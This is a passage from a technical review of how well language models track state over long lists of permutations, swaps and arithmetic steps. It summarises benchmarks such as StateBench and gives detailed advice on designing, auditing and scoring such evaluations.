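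To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no such drop. But at every size, accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

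Self-conditioning has little effect on the exact final score in a permutation task, because the first mistake has usually made the answer wrong already. It matters more in tasks where a model could otherwise recover from a mistake. If past errors raised the error rate from 0.1% to 5%, long-run accuracy on a task where one line in five is a reset would fall from 99.5% to 79%.

### A thousand room swaps

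In November 2026, Lee gave ten models the room-swap documents described earlier, five at each of three lengths. The models could reason in writing but could not run code. Their scores on the 1,000-swap documents varied widely.

| Documents solved, out of five | Models |
|---|---|
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 4 | GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 |
| 1 | Grok 4.7 |
| 0 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra |

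The answer "nobody moved" also solves one of these documents.

Each of the five documents contains 1,000 swaps, and a solver can make a mistake at any of them. To have an even chance of solving all five, a solver can make only about one mistake in 7,000 swaps. If mistakes are independent, a perfect score puts the error rate below one in 1,700 with 95% confidence. A score of zero is much less informative, because error rates of one in 300 and one in three can both produce it.

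The successful models used many reasoning tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 28 per swap at the greater length. GPT-6.2 Sol used about 11 per swap. Nemotron-3-Ultra failed on every long document because it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer.

Lee then asked models only to list the two names on each line, while an ordinary program combined the swaps. Seven models did this at all three lengths and solved every document. They included the four that had solved none of the long documents alone, so those four could read the individual swaps. Two models with only 4 billion parameters did slightly worse. One misread one swap out of 4,950, the other misread two out of 5,000, and each misreading made a whole document wrong.

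Lee works for Attractor Dynamics, which has a commercial interest in this way of dividing the work. The company has withheld its trained components and grants no patent licence. Lee also shows that reading the lines does not require a language model when the documents have a fixed format. A simple text pattern and the same program solved all 15 documents, taking less than a millisecond for 1,000 swaps.

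Written reasoning made a large difference even on very short lists. In another test, Lee gave models a stream of permutations of five items. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.5-0.8B was right about 296 of 299 single events but only 2 of 299 pairs. The much larger Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 of 100 pairs. It typically used a recency heuristic, repeating the latest event as if it were the state.

When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its steps, it solved 96 of 100 pairs of events, all 200 lists of 8, 16 or 32 events, and 24 of 25 lists of 64. It kept every intermediate state right in 6 of 8 lists of 128 events and in 1 of 4 lists of 256. A constant error rate can't explain all of these results. Four failures in 100 pairs amount to about 2% per event, which would spoil nearly half of the lists of 32 events, so the failures on pairs must have had some other cause.

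### Four versions of the same program

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which Jackson Petty, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published in the same month, compares the four kinds of assignment. Each problem in its benchmark, StateBench, begins as a program that swaps the values of variables and sometimes gives one a new value. A second version replaces the swaps with additions, modulo a fixed number, that produce the same values. A third assigns those values directly. In the fourth and easiest version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so any assignment to the variable in question gives the answer.

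All four versions have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same places. The original program contains at most 64 new values, however long it is, so a long program consists almost entirely of swaps.

The researchers trained small models of 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs with up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easiest versions at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer programs, and they never fully learned the version with swaps. Recurrent networks based on DeltaNet handled the three easiest versions at every length. On swaps, the best of these networks worked on programs up to about ten times the training length.

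DeltaNet with β between 0 and 1 unexpectedly learned the additions, although an earlier theorem seemed to show that such a network couldn't even compute parity. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round. The paper gives a matrix that, with rounding to the nearest 1/25, turns the pair (9/25, 8/25) into (10/25, 7/25) and then back. By alternating between these two pairs, such a network can track whether a number is odd or even.

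General models that had not trained on the task did worse. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models reached about 90% on plain assignments. On swaps, they did no better than guessing among five options at any length. The researchers wrote every problem in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions and a story about people in rooms, and these scores are from each model's best format.

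The commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to write out the final value of every variable. All four did well on the two versions without additions or swaps. On the other two versions, accuracy fell as length increased, reaching chance (close to zero here) somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

A steady error rate would produce much the same pattern. Judging by StateBench's token counts, a 32,000-token problem has very roughly 1,000 to 2,000 assignments. If a model gets one line in 300 wrong, it has a 0.7% chance of making no mistakes over 1,500 invertible updates. With plain assignments to eight variables, only the last line about each variable counts, and the model has a 97% chance of reading all eight correctly. The gap between the versions therefore doesn't show that a single swap is harder for the models than a single assignment. It also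 isn't evidence of the depth limit from complexity theory, because that limit separates swaps from additions, and these models failed on both.

The researchers measured sensitivity in CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, to find out whether real programs resemble the harder versions. The programs fell into two main groups, one in which hardly any step mattered and one in which nearly all did. The paper concludes that understanding code requires the harder kind of state tracking. This slightly overstates the result, because every line of a short function can matter even if the function involves no swaps or repeated addition. The functions may also not be typical of human code, because a language model wrote them.

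### Lost track or ran out of space

The two papers' results for Claude Opus 5.5 seem to conflict: the model solved all of Lee's 1,000-swap documents but scored near zero on long StateBench problems. To investigate, Lee reran part of StateBench with 30 problems per condition and a limit of 16,384 output tokens.

| Model and problems | Correct | Reached the limit | Correct among finished replies | Correct with four times the limit and more effort |
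|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, additions, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 | not tested |
| Opus 5.5, swaps, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol, additions, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swaps, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, additions, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swaps, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 2 |

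On additions, Opus was right every time it finished, so the output limit explains its score of 17 out of 30. On swaps it finished only six replies, too few to show how well it would do with a higher limit. One of its four correct answers on swaps came from a reply that reached the limit after stating the result. The 1,000 room swaps had taken Opus about 25,000 reasoning tokens, so a limit of 16,384 would have stopped it on those documents too.

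The GPT-6 models, by contrast, nearly always finished, but their answers were nearly always wrong. Raising the limit and the reasoning effort together barely helped, which supports StateBench's result for these models. Luna also failed on all five documents with 1,000 swaps, so the two papers' results agree for that model.

Sol is harder to judge because Lee's perfect score belongs to GPT-6.1 Sol, a later version than the one in the StateBench runs. StateBench problems can also have up to 16 variables, compared with five people in Lee's test, and their lists may be longer. No experiment separates the effects of these differences. The safest conclusion is that some current models can follow about 1,000 invertible updates in a simple format if they have room to write, while others lose track of the state well before that, even with room left.

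When the models only extracted the events from these problems and Lee's program combined them, they solved 29 or 30 out of 30 in every condition. Models that could write and run their own code solved between 24 and 30. The GPT-6 models again failed at combining the updates.

### When each step is harder

In a room swap, each step is almost trivial. When the steps are harder, a model can fail either by losing track or by getting a step wrong. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. Over 55,000 problems, average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

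The averages don't fit a single error rate per step. An accuracy of 63% after 5 steps implies an error rate of nearly 9% per step, and at that rate models would almost never complete 95 steps correctly. The averages combine models that almost always fail with models that often succeed, and additions with much harder divisions. One of the 15 models scored 1.5% overall, and another scored 60%.

Not all of these steps matter, either. A setting called *look-back* controls how far back a step may reach for its inputs. At a look-back of 1, each step must combine the latest result with the second starting number, so every step feeds the next. At a look-back of 2, it combines two values out of three, and some results are never used. In one example, a step computes S6, but the final step adds S2 and S5, so S6 doesn't affect the answer. A short calculation shows that in long procedures with this setting,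 about one step in seven has no effect on the answer.

A faster method can exist even at a look-back of 1. If all N steps are additions, each adds the same number y to the total, so the answer is x + N·y. Every step affects the answer, but a solver can count the steps and multiply instead of working through them one by one.

Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values of the ten models that usually showed their work. The share of steps completed before the first mistake fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest. It also fell from 46% to 38% as look-back rose from 1 to 7, although fewer steps matter when look-back is longer. Using the wrong earlier value became a more common first mistake, so finding the inputs seems to be part of the difficulty.

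In the longest procedures, 43% of the replies marked wrong contained no readable answer, rather than an arithmetic error. The prompt had given conflicting instructions, asking for all the steps but also for only the answer. One of the researchers works at Soket AI, which develops language models, but the test included none of its models and no commercial frontier models.

In the main setting of Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, exact software tools did the arithmetic. The model, gpt-oss-120b, only had to carry four 32-bit numbers through 196 tool calls and rearrange them after each round. With one provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 (62%) were correct. If mistakes were independent, that success rate would imply about one mistake per 400 calls. The most common mistake was in rearranging the four numbers, after which the state stayed wrong to the end.

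The 62% success rate leaves out 71 runs that never produced a digest. Including them lowers it to 20%, but some of those 71 were development runs that the researchers had stopped, so neither figure is a reliable estimate. On another provider's servers, the same model produced only two digests, both wrong. Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without it, runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Pai and Xian both work for LeanMCP, which provides software for connecting AI models to tools.

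In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) had models act as Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They generated 116 random machines that halt after 8 to 128 steps and ran each twice on each of four models, for 928 runs in total. The model carried out one step per message, and a run ended at its first mistake. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 steps. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was below 25% from step 60 onwards.

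This figure is the share of runs with no mistakes up to that point, although the paper describes it as the model getting only about a quarter of its steps right. If 25% of runs have no mistakes after 60 steps, the model gets nearly 98% of individual steps right. The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Lima and colleagues ran every machine once with the full conversation in view and once with only the current tape. The tape and the rules contain everything needed for the next step, yet the models did better with the full conversation. This is consistent with self-conditioning because each run ended at the first mistake, so the history contained only correct steps.

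Even a single update is harder to identify when it is described in ordinary prose. Lee used public records from software projects, in which people comment on a task and change its recorded details. A comment such as "moving this to the next release" indicates a change but doesn't name the release. On 500 free-form comments, a 4-billion-parameter model that Lee had trained on other projects found the new value 68.8% of the time. Guessing from how often each value occurred in the training projects was right 61.0% of the time. When the comment stated the change explicitly, the model was right 92% of the time.

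Each of these questions can be answered from the latest update or the original value, so misreading one comment doesn't affect later answers. A solver that read each update with 69% accuracy would have almost no chance of getting through a chain of 20 invertible updates without an error.

### Counting identical items

The steps in counting are very easy. Each item adds 1 to the total, so every item matters, although their order doesn't. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports how far 205 models can count a row of identical items before they are wrong more often than right. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

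The models' accuracy stayed near 100% almost up to their limit, then typically fell from above 80% to below 20% within a tenth of that length. This doesn't look like mistakes slowly accumulating, because a constant error rate would produce a more gradual decline. A solver that is right half the time on 100 items would be right 80% of the time on 32 and 20% of the time on 232. Some wrong answers do suggest a single slip that persisted. In one test of Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of the 47 wrong answers beyond the limit were exactly 100 too low.

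Among 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in score was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. The paper suggests that this is because the items are all alike, so a model can write "37 so far", but nothing in the row shows which item that count belongs to.

Lists of distinct updates don't have this problem. Three models in the study followed chains of references, streams of updates and a small automaton over inputs up to several times as long as those they could count. The lines in Lee's documents are numbered, so a model can write the arrangement after line 400 and then look for line 401. Serval's small model received its records one at a time and wrote the count beside each. It counted to 400 without a mistake in every run with no extra text before the records.

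## Building and checking a task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an AI agent. The agent should succeed at the task exactly when it has the ability being tested, and the score should record a success exactly when the agent succeeds. Permutation tasks make the second condition easy to meet, because a few lines of code can work out the right answer, but the first takes more planning.

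### From a claim to a list of updates

An evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim that the score should support. For example: "Without running code, the model can apply 100 successive rearrangements of five values and report the result correctly at least 99% of the time."
2. Choose a group and a way to draw steps from it. With independent, uniform draws from A5, a solver who lacks any one line has a guess rate of 1/60. Parity gives nothing away, because every element of A5 is even.
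3. Choose the readout. Asking for all five values in writing leaves the fewest shortcuts.
4. Generate each list together with a *matched control*, a list of the same length and layout, with the same variables, in which every line overwrites the old values.
5. Write each pair in several surface formats, such as code, a spreadsheet and a story.
6. Audit the lists with solvers that use only part of the information, and compare their scores with the ones that the mathematics predicts.
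7. Fix the number of lists, the scoring rule, the output limit and the permitted tools, and only then test a model.

The claim determines many of the later choices. In the example, it determines how long the lists are and how many the evaluator needs, and it rules out tools. *Measuring what Matters*, which reviewed 445 benchmarks, found a weakness in nearly every paper, whether in defining the phenomenon, choosing the task, measuring success or interpreting the result. It offers a checklist and recommends that designers publish their answers as an appendix.

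A short program can carry out steps 2 to 4:

```
row = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]            # values of a, b, c, d, e
for t = 1 to n:
    w = random order of the letters a, b, c, d, e
    if w is an odd permutation:
        exchange the last two letters of w
    row = the old values of the letters in w, in that order
    add "a, b, c, d, e = " + w    to the test list
    add "a, b, c, d, e = " + row  to the control list
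answer = row
```

Exchanging two letters turns an odd permutation into an even one. Each of the 60 even permutations can therefore arise in two ways, directly or through this correction, so all 60 are equally likely.

With n = 4, the program might produce this pair. Every line begins with "a, b, c, d, e =".

| Line | Test list | Control list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
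| 1 | b, c, a, d, e | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 2 | b, a, c, e, d | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| 3 | b, c, d, e, a | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 4 | a, e, c, b, d | 2, 3, 5, 1, 4 |

On line 1 of the test list, a takes the old value of b, b takes that of c, and c takes that of a. The control list shows the values after each line, and the answer to both lists is 2, 3, 5, 1, 4. A scoring program reads five numbers from the model's reply and gives a point only if they all match the answer. The reply 2, 3, 5, 4, 1 gets no point, although three of its values are right.

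Some wrong answers show what the model did. Applying line 4 alone to the starting values gives 1, 5, 3, 2, 4. Taking lines 1 and 2 in the wrong order gives 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. A model that reverses every assignment, for instance by moving the value of a to b on line 1, ends with 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The direction of an assignment is clear in code but would be ambiguous in a sentence such as "a goes with b".

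### What the control keeps equal

The two lists pass through the same states and have the same answer, differing only in whether a line refers to earlier values or states new ones. If a model solves the controls but not the test lists, the length of the text and the form of the answer can't explain the failure. The model might still be unable to apply even a single permutation, so the evaluator should also include lists of one or two lines.

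The control can also test whether a model can find a distant line. If asked for the values after line 3 of 100, the model doesn't have to calculate anything, but it has to look far back in the text.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses this method to derive the four versions of each StateBench problem. The versions only roughly match in length, with a median of 1,250 tokens for problems with swaps and 1,160 for those with plain assignments. The hardest version keeps some lines that overwrite values, so the guess rate of 1/60 or 1/120 doesn't apply to it.

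StateBench's six formats also include cubes to paint, coloured status lights and "magic numbers" hidden in an essay. Several formats are needed because a model can do well in one and fail in another. All six spread a swap over three lines with the help of a spare variable:

```
TMP <- a
a <- c
c <- TMP
```

An evaluator who audits the task by hiding lines has to hide all three of these lines together. If only the first is missing, a solver who knows the pattern can fill it in, because the other two show that a and c are changing places. The A5 example avoids this problem because each permutation takes up one line.

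In a multiple-choice task, all the options need the right parity, but that doesn't rule out every shortcut. If the designer makes each wrong option by changing part of the right answer, the right answer tends to be the option that most resembles the others. A solver can then pick it without reading the list.

### Audits and the scores they should produce

The table gives the expected scores for lists of 100 lines, with the starting values always visible and all five final values required.

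| Audit | Test list | Control list |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from the last 10 lines | 1.7% | 100% |
| Best guess with one random line hidden | 1.7% | 99.0% |
| Original answer, after two random lines change places | 8.3% | 98.0% |
| Original answer, after a full shuffle | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Best guess from parity alone | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Answering "nobody moved" | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Parser with an executor | 100% | 100% |

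*Last lines and hidden lines.* On the test list, the last-line score and the hidden-line score are both 1/60. If a model does clearly better with a line hidden, either the text must be revealing the line in some other way or the steps are not independent. A model that guesses on 299 such lists would get about five right on average, and ten or more only about 3% of the time. On the control, hiding a line matters only if it is the last one.

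*Shuffled lines.* These two rows show how often the original list's answer is still right after its lines are reordered. *Hultman Numbers and Generalized Commuting Probability in Finite Groups* (Cherniavsky, Levit and colleagues, 2014) studies this probability for every possible reordering. When two lines swap places, it equals the chance that two random elements of the group commute, which is the number of conjugacy classes divided by the size of the group. *Conjugacy classes* are the families of rearrangements of the same kind, which are also used to show that A5 is simple. A5 has five of them, so the probability is 5/60, or 8.3%. Moving a single line to another place gives the same probability.

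With more thorough shuffles, the probability approaches 1/60 for A5. It also approaches 1/60 for S5, although S5 has 120 elements, because reordering the lines can't change the parity of the result. For addition modulo 60, the probability is always 100%, so this audit can't test whether a model takes the order into account.

Lee used shuffled documents to confirm that the models were reading the swaps in order. A model that does this should solve shuffled lists as often as unshuffled ones when the evaluator recalculates the answers, but it should match the original answers only 1.7% of the time.

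The scores for parity and "nobody moved" should both equal the guess rate. The evaluator should calculate the "nobody moved" score on the actual lists, because a small set can easily contain too many lists that end where they began.

A parser extracts the update from each line, and an executor applies the updates in order. The evaluator should write this program separately from the generator and give it only the finished text. A score below 100% means the text and the answer key disagree. As with Lee's documents, a perfect score also shows that reading the lines doesn't require a language model.

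### Tools, output limits and scoring

If a model may run code, it can write the parser and executor itself. The test then measures whether the model can recognise the problem and program a solution. A user may care about that ability, but the score no longer supports the claim in step 1. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested three GPT-5 models on a range of generated problems and report that overall accuracy fell by 17%, 16% and 44% without tools.

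The output limit has to leave room for the model's written working. In Lee's tests, Qwen3.8-27B wrote 230 to 250 tokens for each permutation of five items. At that rate, a list of 100 permutations takes about 24,000 tokens, and a limit of 16,384 would stop the model around the 70th.

Srivastava and colleagues estimate how many tokens each problem needs, reserve 15% of the model's limit for reasoning, and shrink the problem until it fits. This avoids counting a shortage of tokens as an error, but models with different limits may receive problems of different sizes. Reserving 15% would also be far too little for a list of swaps, because in Lee's room-swap documents the answer took about 45 tokens and the reasoning took thousands. When comparing models, it is better to give them all the same lists and ample tokens, and to report unfinished replies separately from wrong answers.

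The evaluator also has to decide whether to score only the final state or every state along the way. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in a list of 100 permutations. The final state is wrong wherever the mistake occurs, but the share of correct states depends on its position. If the mistake is on line 2, only one state is right, and if it is on line 99, 98 are right. Checking each state against the model's own previous state gives 99 correct steps in both cases. This better measures how reliably the model applies an update.

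However, asking for every state changes the task, because the model must write down the state after each line. The result then doesn't show whether the model could have answered directly or combined several lines at once.

Scoring intermediate states can also reveal errors that scoring only the final state would miss. On lists of 64 permutations, Qwen3.8-27B got the final state right for 24 of 25 lists but every state right for only 23, so at least one list had a wrong intermediate state and a correct final state. A second random mistake in S5 would cancel the first only once in 119 times, so the model probably wrote down one state incorrectly but continued from the correct one.

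### How many lists are enough

If a model solves all N lists, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least p, where

p^N = 0.05

A model with a success rate below p has less than a 5% chance of answering all N lists correctly if N is at least ln 0.05 / ln p. For p = 0.99, that is 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 lists, all answered correctly. Supporting a success rate of 90% takes only 29 lists, while 99.9% takes 2,995. Some models answered correctly on all five of Lee's 1,000-swap documents, which supports a success rate of only 55% on documents of that length.

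With one failure in 299, the lower limit drops to 98.4%. To support 99% despite one failure, the evaluator needs 473 lists. This follows from the chance that a model with a 99% success rate fails at most once:

0.99^473 + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 = 0.0498

The evaluator has to choose between 299 and 473 lists before seeing any results. If they instead run 299 and add 174 more when there is exactly one failure, a model with a true success rate of 99% would pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

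Lee faced this situation with a small model trained to read permutations. The model read every event correctly in all 299 of its first test windows, but failed on one of 299 when the test was repeated on a new machine. Lee then ran a new sample of 473, which also had one failure, and reported the samples separately. Before running the new sample, Lee had hashed its random seeds. A hash acts as a fingerprint, so others can check that nobody replaced unfavourable seeds later.

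Each list counts as one trial, however many lines it has, because mistakes within a list can share a cause. The evaluator should compare each test list with its paired control. Suppose the model solves only the control in five pairs and never solves only the test list. If the two kinds of list are equally hard, the chance that all five pairs would favor the control is 1 in 32. *Measuring what Matters* found that benchmark papers rarely include any statistical test.

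### What fresh lists prevent

A model may have seen a published question during training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this *test-data contamination* and distinguishes it from *task contamination*, in which the training data contain other examples of the same kind of problem. The paper compares a model that has seen three school maths questions of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second may be able to answer it by completing a familiar pattern.

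Generating new lists for each evaluation prevents the model from remembering the answers, provided there are enough possible lists. Srivastava and colleagues draw each problem from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities. They calculate that a training set with fewer than 10¹² problems would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a given test problem. With A5, there are 60ⁿ possible lists of n lines. Four lines give only about 13 million lists, but nine give about 10¹⁶.

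Fresh lists do not prevent task contamination. Srivastava and colleagues accept this and count learning a general method from similar problems as genuine learning. Developers can use a generator for training as easily as for testing. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) is a collection of generators that can produce unlimited training examples, and StateBench can also generate training data.

How much a model's practice on the task matters depends on the claim. If a model multiplies permutations correctly after a great deal of practice, its score still shows that it can multiply permutations, but it is weaker evidence that the model can follow other kinds of history.

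An evaluator can look for the effects of practice by testing on formats left out of training. Lee trained a reader on StateBench problems in several formats, including code and spreadsheets. With an exact program combining the updates, the reader solved all 576 code problems and 575 of 576 spreadsheet problems. Another reader, trained on two other formats, solved none of the spreadsheet problems. The two readers used different language models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how narrow such training can be. The evaluator can also disguise the group. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron also form A5, so a list of rotations can have the same multiplication table without looking like a list of assignments.

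### Controlling what later steps need

The test list and its control also differ in how much a solver has to remember. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) show how to measure this in *Dude, Where's My State?*. They treat two histories as equivalent if every possible continuation requires the same answers after both. If the histories fall into N such classes, a solver that can't look back has to carry forward at least log₂ N bits, a minimum they call the *Execution Information Requirement*.

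At any point before the last line of the test list, the five variables can be in any of 60 arrangements. Each arrangement leads to a different answer, so finding the answer requires log₂ 60, or about 5.9, bits of information about the earlier lines. The control requires none, because the next line replaces all the values.

A task can require a solver to carry many bits without having step dependence. Finding the largest of a long list of four-digit numbers requires carrying 13.3 bits, more than twice as many as for A5, yet most of the numbers could be slightly different without affecting the answer.

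Mehrotra and colleagues' framework, LACUNA, generates tasks in which each step combines a new input with the results of earlier steps. The researchers can change the operation, or limit which earlier results are available to the model, without changing the number of steps or the links between them. In one set of experiments, each of 64 steps could refer to any of the previous 16 results. The table gives three models' average accuracy over all steps, with all 16 results available and with only the latest 12.

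| Operation | 16 results visible | 12 results visible |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a stored value | 100% | 88% |
| Take the largest value | 100% | 84% |
| Add, keeping the last four digits | 100% | 29% |

The sums and maximums used the same pattern of links, so comparing them is another matched control. One wrong input always makes a sum wrong, along with the later sums that use it, but often leaves a maximum unchanged. In one run with sums, the model made 19 errors where a result was missing and 26 more by correctly adding numbers that were already wrong.

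Mehrotra and colleagues checked that missing information caused the errors by restoring it. When the task was to repeat stored values, this raised accuracy on the affected steps to 100%, compared with 11% when nothing was added and 0% when an irrelevant value of the same length was added. They attributed errors to missing information only for models that could do the task with all the information available. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 4% on the sums with all the information, but 100% when it also had a calculator, so its errors there came from arithmetic.

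Withholding information works only if nothing else gives it away. Mehrotra and colleagues made 18,068 checks for leaks, for example through the length or order of the messages, and found none.

The same intervention could show why a model fails on a list of 100 permutations. The evaluator inserts the correct values after line 50 and runs the model again. If the model's first error came before that point, it should now do about as well as on a list of 50. In a separate run, the evaluator inserts the values from a different list. A model that continues from them without a mistake will end with a wrong answer, which the evaluator can calculate in advance.

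## What success and failure show about reasoning

Suppose an evaluator has built a permutation task, audited it and found that a model solves nearly every list. Anyone who takes that score as evidence of reasoning is relying on an argument like this:

1. The answer depends on every step.
2. So a solver that scores well above the guess rate used every step.
3. So it carried out the multi-step computation.
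4. So it reasoned.

The proof about groups establishes the starting point when every step is an independent, uniform draw. Each conclusion after that needs something more.

### From the score to the steps

Suppose the steps come from A5, and a solver reads every line on some lists but misses at least one line on the others. Where it misses a line, it is right one time in 60. This holds even if the solver decides as it goes along which line to skip, because the lines it has read reveal nothing about the rest. If it reads every line on a share u of the lists, its accuracy a can be at most u + (1 − u)/60, which gives

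u ≥ (60a − 1)/59

A score of 99% therefore means that the solver used every line on at least 99.0% of the lists, and a score of 50% means at least 49.2%. With random swaps of five people, a solver that misses a line is right up to 10% of the time, so a score of 50% guarantees only that it used every line on 44% of the lists. If one swap is far more common than the rest, a solver can skip a line on every list and still score well. Inferring from a score that the solver used every line is therefore sound only for a stated distribution of steps.

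A solver can also use every line without using all the information in it. A solver that follows only one of the five items needs something from every line, yet it has a one-in-12 chance of guessing the full arrangement, which is five times the guess rate. The next conclusion therefore requires a score close to 100%, not just one well above the guess rate.

### From the steps to the computation

A solver that gets nearly every fresh list right has found the product, but its score doesn't show how. Small transformers trained on the same permutations learned different algorithms, and a scan skips most of the states that a reader would write down. The claim that the model "carried out the computation" is therefore safe only if it means that the model combined all the steps correctly, not that it passed through every arrangement in turn.

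The difference can matter to a user, because a solver that multiplies the lines in blocks of ten may give the correct final arrangement and still be unable to give the one after line 437.

### What counts as reasoning

The last conclusion depends on how reasoning is defined. *Measuring AI Reasoning* defines it as a search through intermediate states in which both the next step and when to stop depend on the states reached so far. Following a list of swaps meets neither condition, because the list dictates every step and the solver stops at the end of it.

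The paper traces its definition back to Descartes and Locke, but the two would classify working through a list of swaps differently. In the passage it cites, Descartes describes deduction as inferring what follows necessarily from things known with certainty. The final arrangement follows necessarily from the starting one and the swaps, so working it out is deduction. Locke describes the mind searching for intermediate ideas that connect two others, which working through the swaps doesn't require.

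The search definition also counts some mechanical procedures as reasoning. One is the rule "swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and stop when no such pair is left". Each swap and the decision to stop depend on the current row, so the rule meets the definition, but applying it is as mechanical as following a list. Choosing steps seems like reasoning only when the solver doesn't already have a routine for choosing them, and whether it has one depends on the solver as much as on the task.

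A task can require serial depth without requiring search. The paper contrasts search with a fixed sequence of function calls, which it suggests a transformer can model in a single pass. But a product in A5 is a fixed sequence of function calls, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute such products at every length.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, ask whether a system's behaviour changes in the right way when the task or the evidence changes, though they don't offer a full definition of reasoning. The behaviour should remain stable when only surface features change and respond when something relevant does. They want evidence of both, because a system can look stable by ignoring the changed feature or look responsive by behaving erratically.

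Permutation lists suit such tests because the evaluator can calculate the right response to any change. Renaming Alice throughout should change only the name, while replacing one swap should change the answer in a predictable way. A harder test adds a correction after line 60, saying that Alice swapped with Carl, not Bob, on line 12. The model can't work out the corrected arrangement from the one after line 60 alone, because the effect of the change depends on lines 13 to 60. A model that handles such corrections has done more than apply the next instruction, though Kim and Kim point out that even this doesn't identify its internal mechanism.

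### Arguing from failure

The argument from failure, that a model that gets the answer wrong can't do the computation and therefore can't reason, is weaker than the argument from success because a wrong answer has many possible causes.

A model can give a wrong answer because of an occasional slip. If it misapplies one update in 1,000 on average, it gets most lists of 1,000 invertible updates wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, would call this a failure of process control, not of reasoning. They use "reasoning" for proposing the next step and "control" for checking steps, going back and deciding when to commit to an answer.

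The model may also reach its output limit, interpret the instructions differently than the evaluator intended, or decline to write out a long routine. These causes leave different signs. A slip leaves correct working up to one wrong state, while an output limit usually leaves no answer. A misreading produces the same kind of error on every list, often one that fits another reading of the instructions. When the model declines to write out the routine, the solution is incomplete and may include a reason.

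*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses whether models can reason about other people's beliefs, and distinguishes three further explanations for failure. The model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may represent the right facts without connecting them to its actions. If the model succeeds with a better prompt, the first explanation is ruled out.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

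In June 2025, six researchers at Apple drew conclusions about reasoning from failure, and the dispute that followed shows how hard such failures are to interpret. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles of adjustable size:

- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
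- In *Checker Jumping*, n red and n blue pieces on a line change sides by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In *River Crossing*, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In *Blocks World*, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

In these puzzles, the solver has to choose the steps as well as track their effects. That brings them closer to the search definition, but it also makes a failure harder to interpret.

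Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

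Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiments for the models' failures in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that the model Claude Opus largely wrote. One decisive objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved.

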